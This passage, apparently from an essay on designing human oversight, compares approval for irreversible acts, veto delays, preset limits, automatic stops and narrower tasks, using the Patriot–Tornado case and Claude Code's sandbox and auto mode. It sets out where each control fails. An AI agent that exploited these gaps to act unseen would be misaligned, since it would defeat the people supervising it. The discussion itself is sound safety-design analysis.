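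### Alternatives where a premise fails

Designers who find that one of the premises is false for some act don't have to choose between full approval and no supervision.

| Alternative | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for irreversible acts only | Final acts are few and can wait | Something has to recognise them first |
| Delay with a veto | The act can wait a little, but not indefinitely | The act goes ahead if nobody looks |
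| Preset limits | Harm comes too fast for any person | They cover only foreseen dangers |
| Automatic stop | A machine can detect the error, and stopping is safe | It stops for false alarms and misses what its detector misses |
| Narrower task | There is no safe state, or too few supervisors | The system does less |

Requiring approval only for irreversible acts suits AI agents well. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and four are irreversible, its user is much more likely to read those four requests than if asked about all 500. But irreversible acts can be hard to identify. Software can easily recognise an email to a customer, but a deleted file is lost for good only if no other copy exists. Treating doubtful cases as irreversible is safer, as long as there aren't so many that the user stops reading the requests.

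A delay with a veto protects people only if somebody looks during the delay. If an agent's emails wait ten minutes before they go out, a user who checks once an hour will see one in six of them in time. The delay is more useful when it comes with an alert or when new information arrives by itself. In the Tornado case, the crew would probably have seen the label change if it had used more of its minute, but waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

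Limits set in advance are most useful where the other options are too slow. The British inquiry thought that Patriot's criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have, which might have spared the Tornado without adding to the Patriot crew's work. For software agents, the equivalent is a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the agent away from anything it could damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do. That upkeep is part of the supervisor's job, and users who find it tedious may give the agent more access than it needs.

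An automatic stop can also hand control back to a person. If Claude Code's check blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking its user for approval. This is sensible because repeated blocks suggest that something is wrong and a paused programming session rarely hurts anyone, but the same rule would be dangerous in a car at speed.

Designers can combine these alternatives in one system. Patriot could fire automatically at targets that look like ballistic missiles and nothing else, and require an operator's approval for anything that might be an aircraft, including the supposed anti-radiation missile over Kuwait. This split would not have saved the F/A-18, because the radar showed a ballistic missile where there was none. Automatic firing would therefore also need confirmation from a different kind of sensor.

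Narrowing the task is the least popular choice, because it gives up some of what the system was meant to do. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as defence, banking and aviation. They propose that an organisation can trust AI only as far as the authority it grants fits its checks, and that granting too much creates unnecessary risk while granting too little creates unnecessary friction. Eighteen interviews cannot confirm this idea, and they offer it for others to test. By their reasoning, a company with three trained supervisors and enough work for 30 should either hire more supervisors or give its agents less to do.
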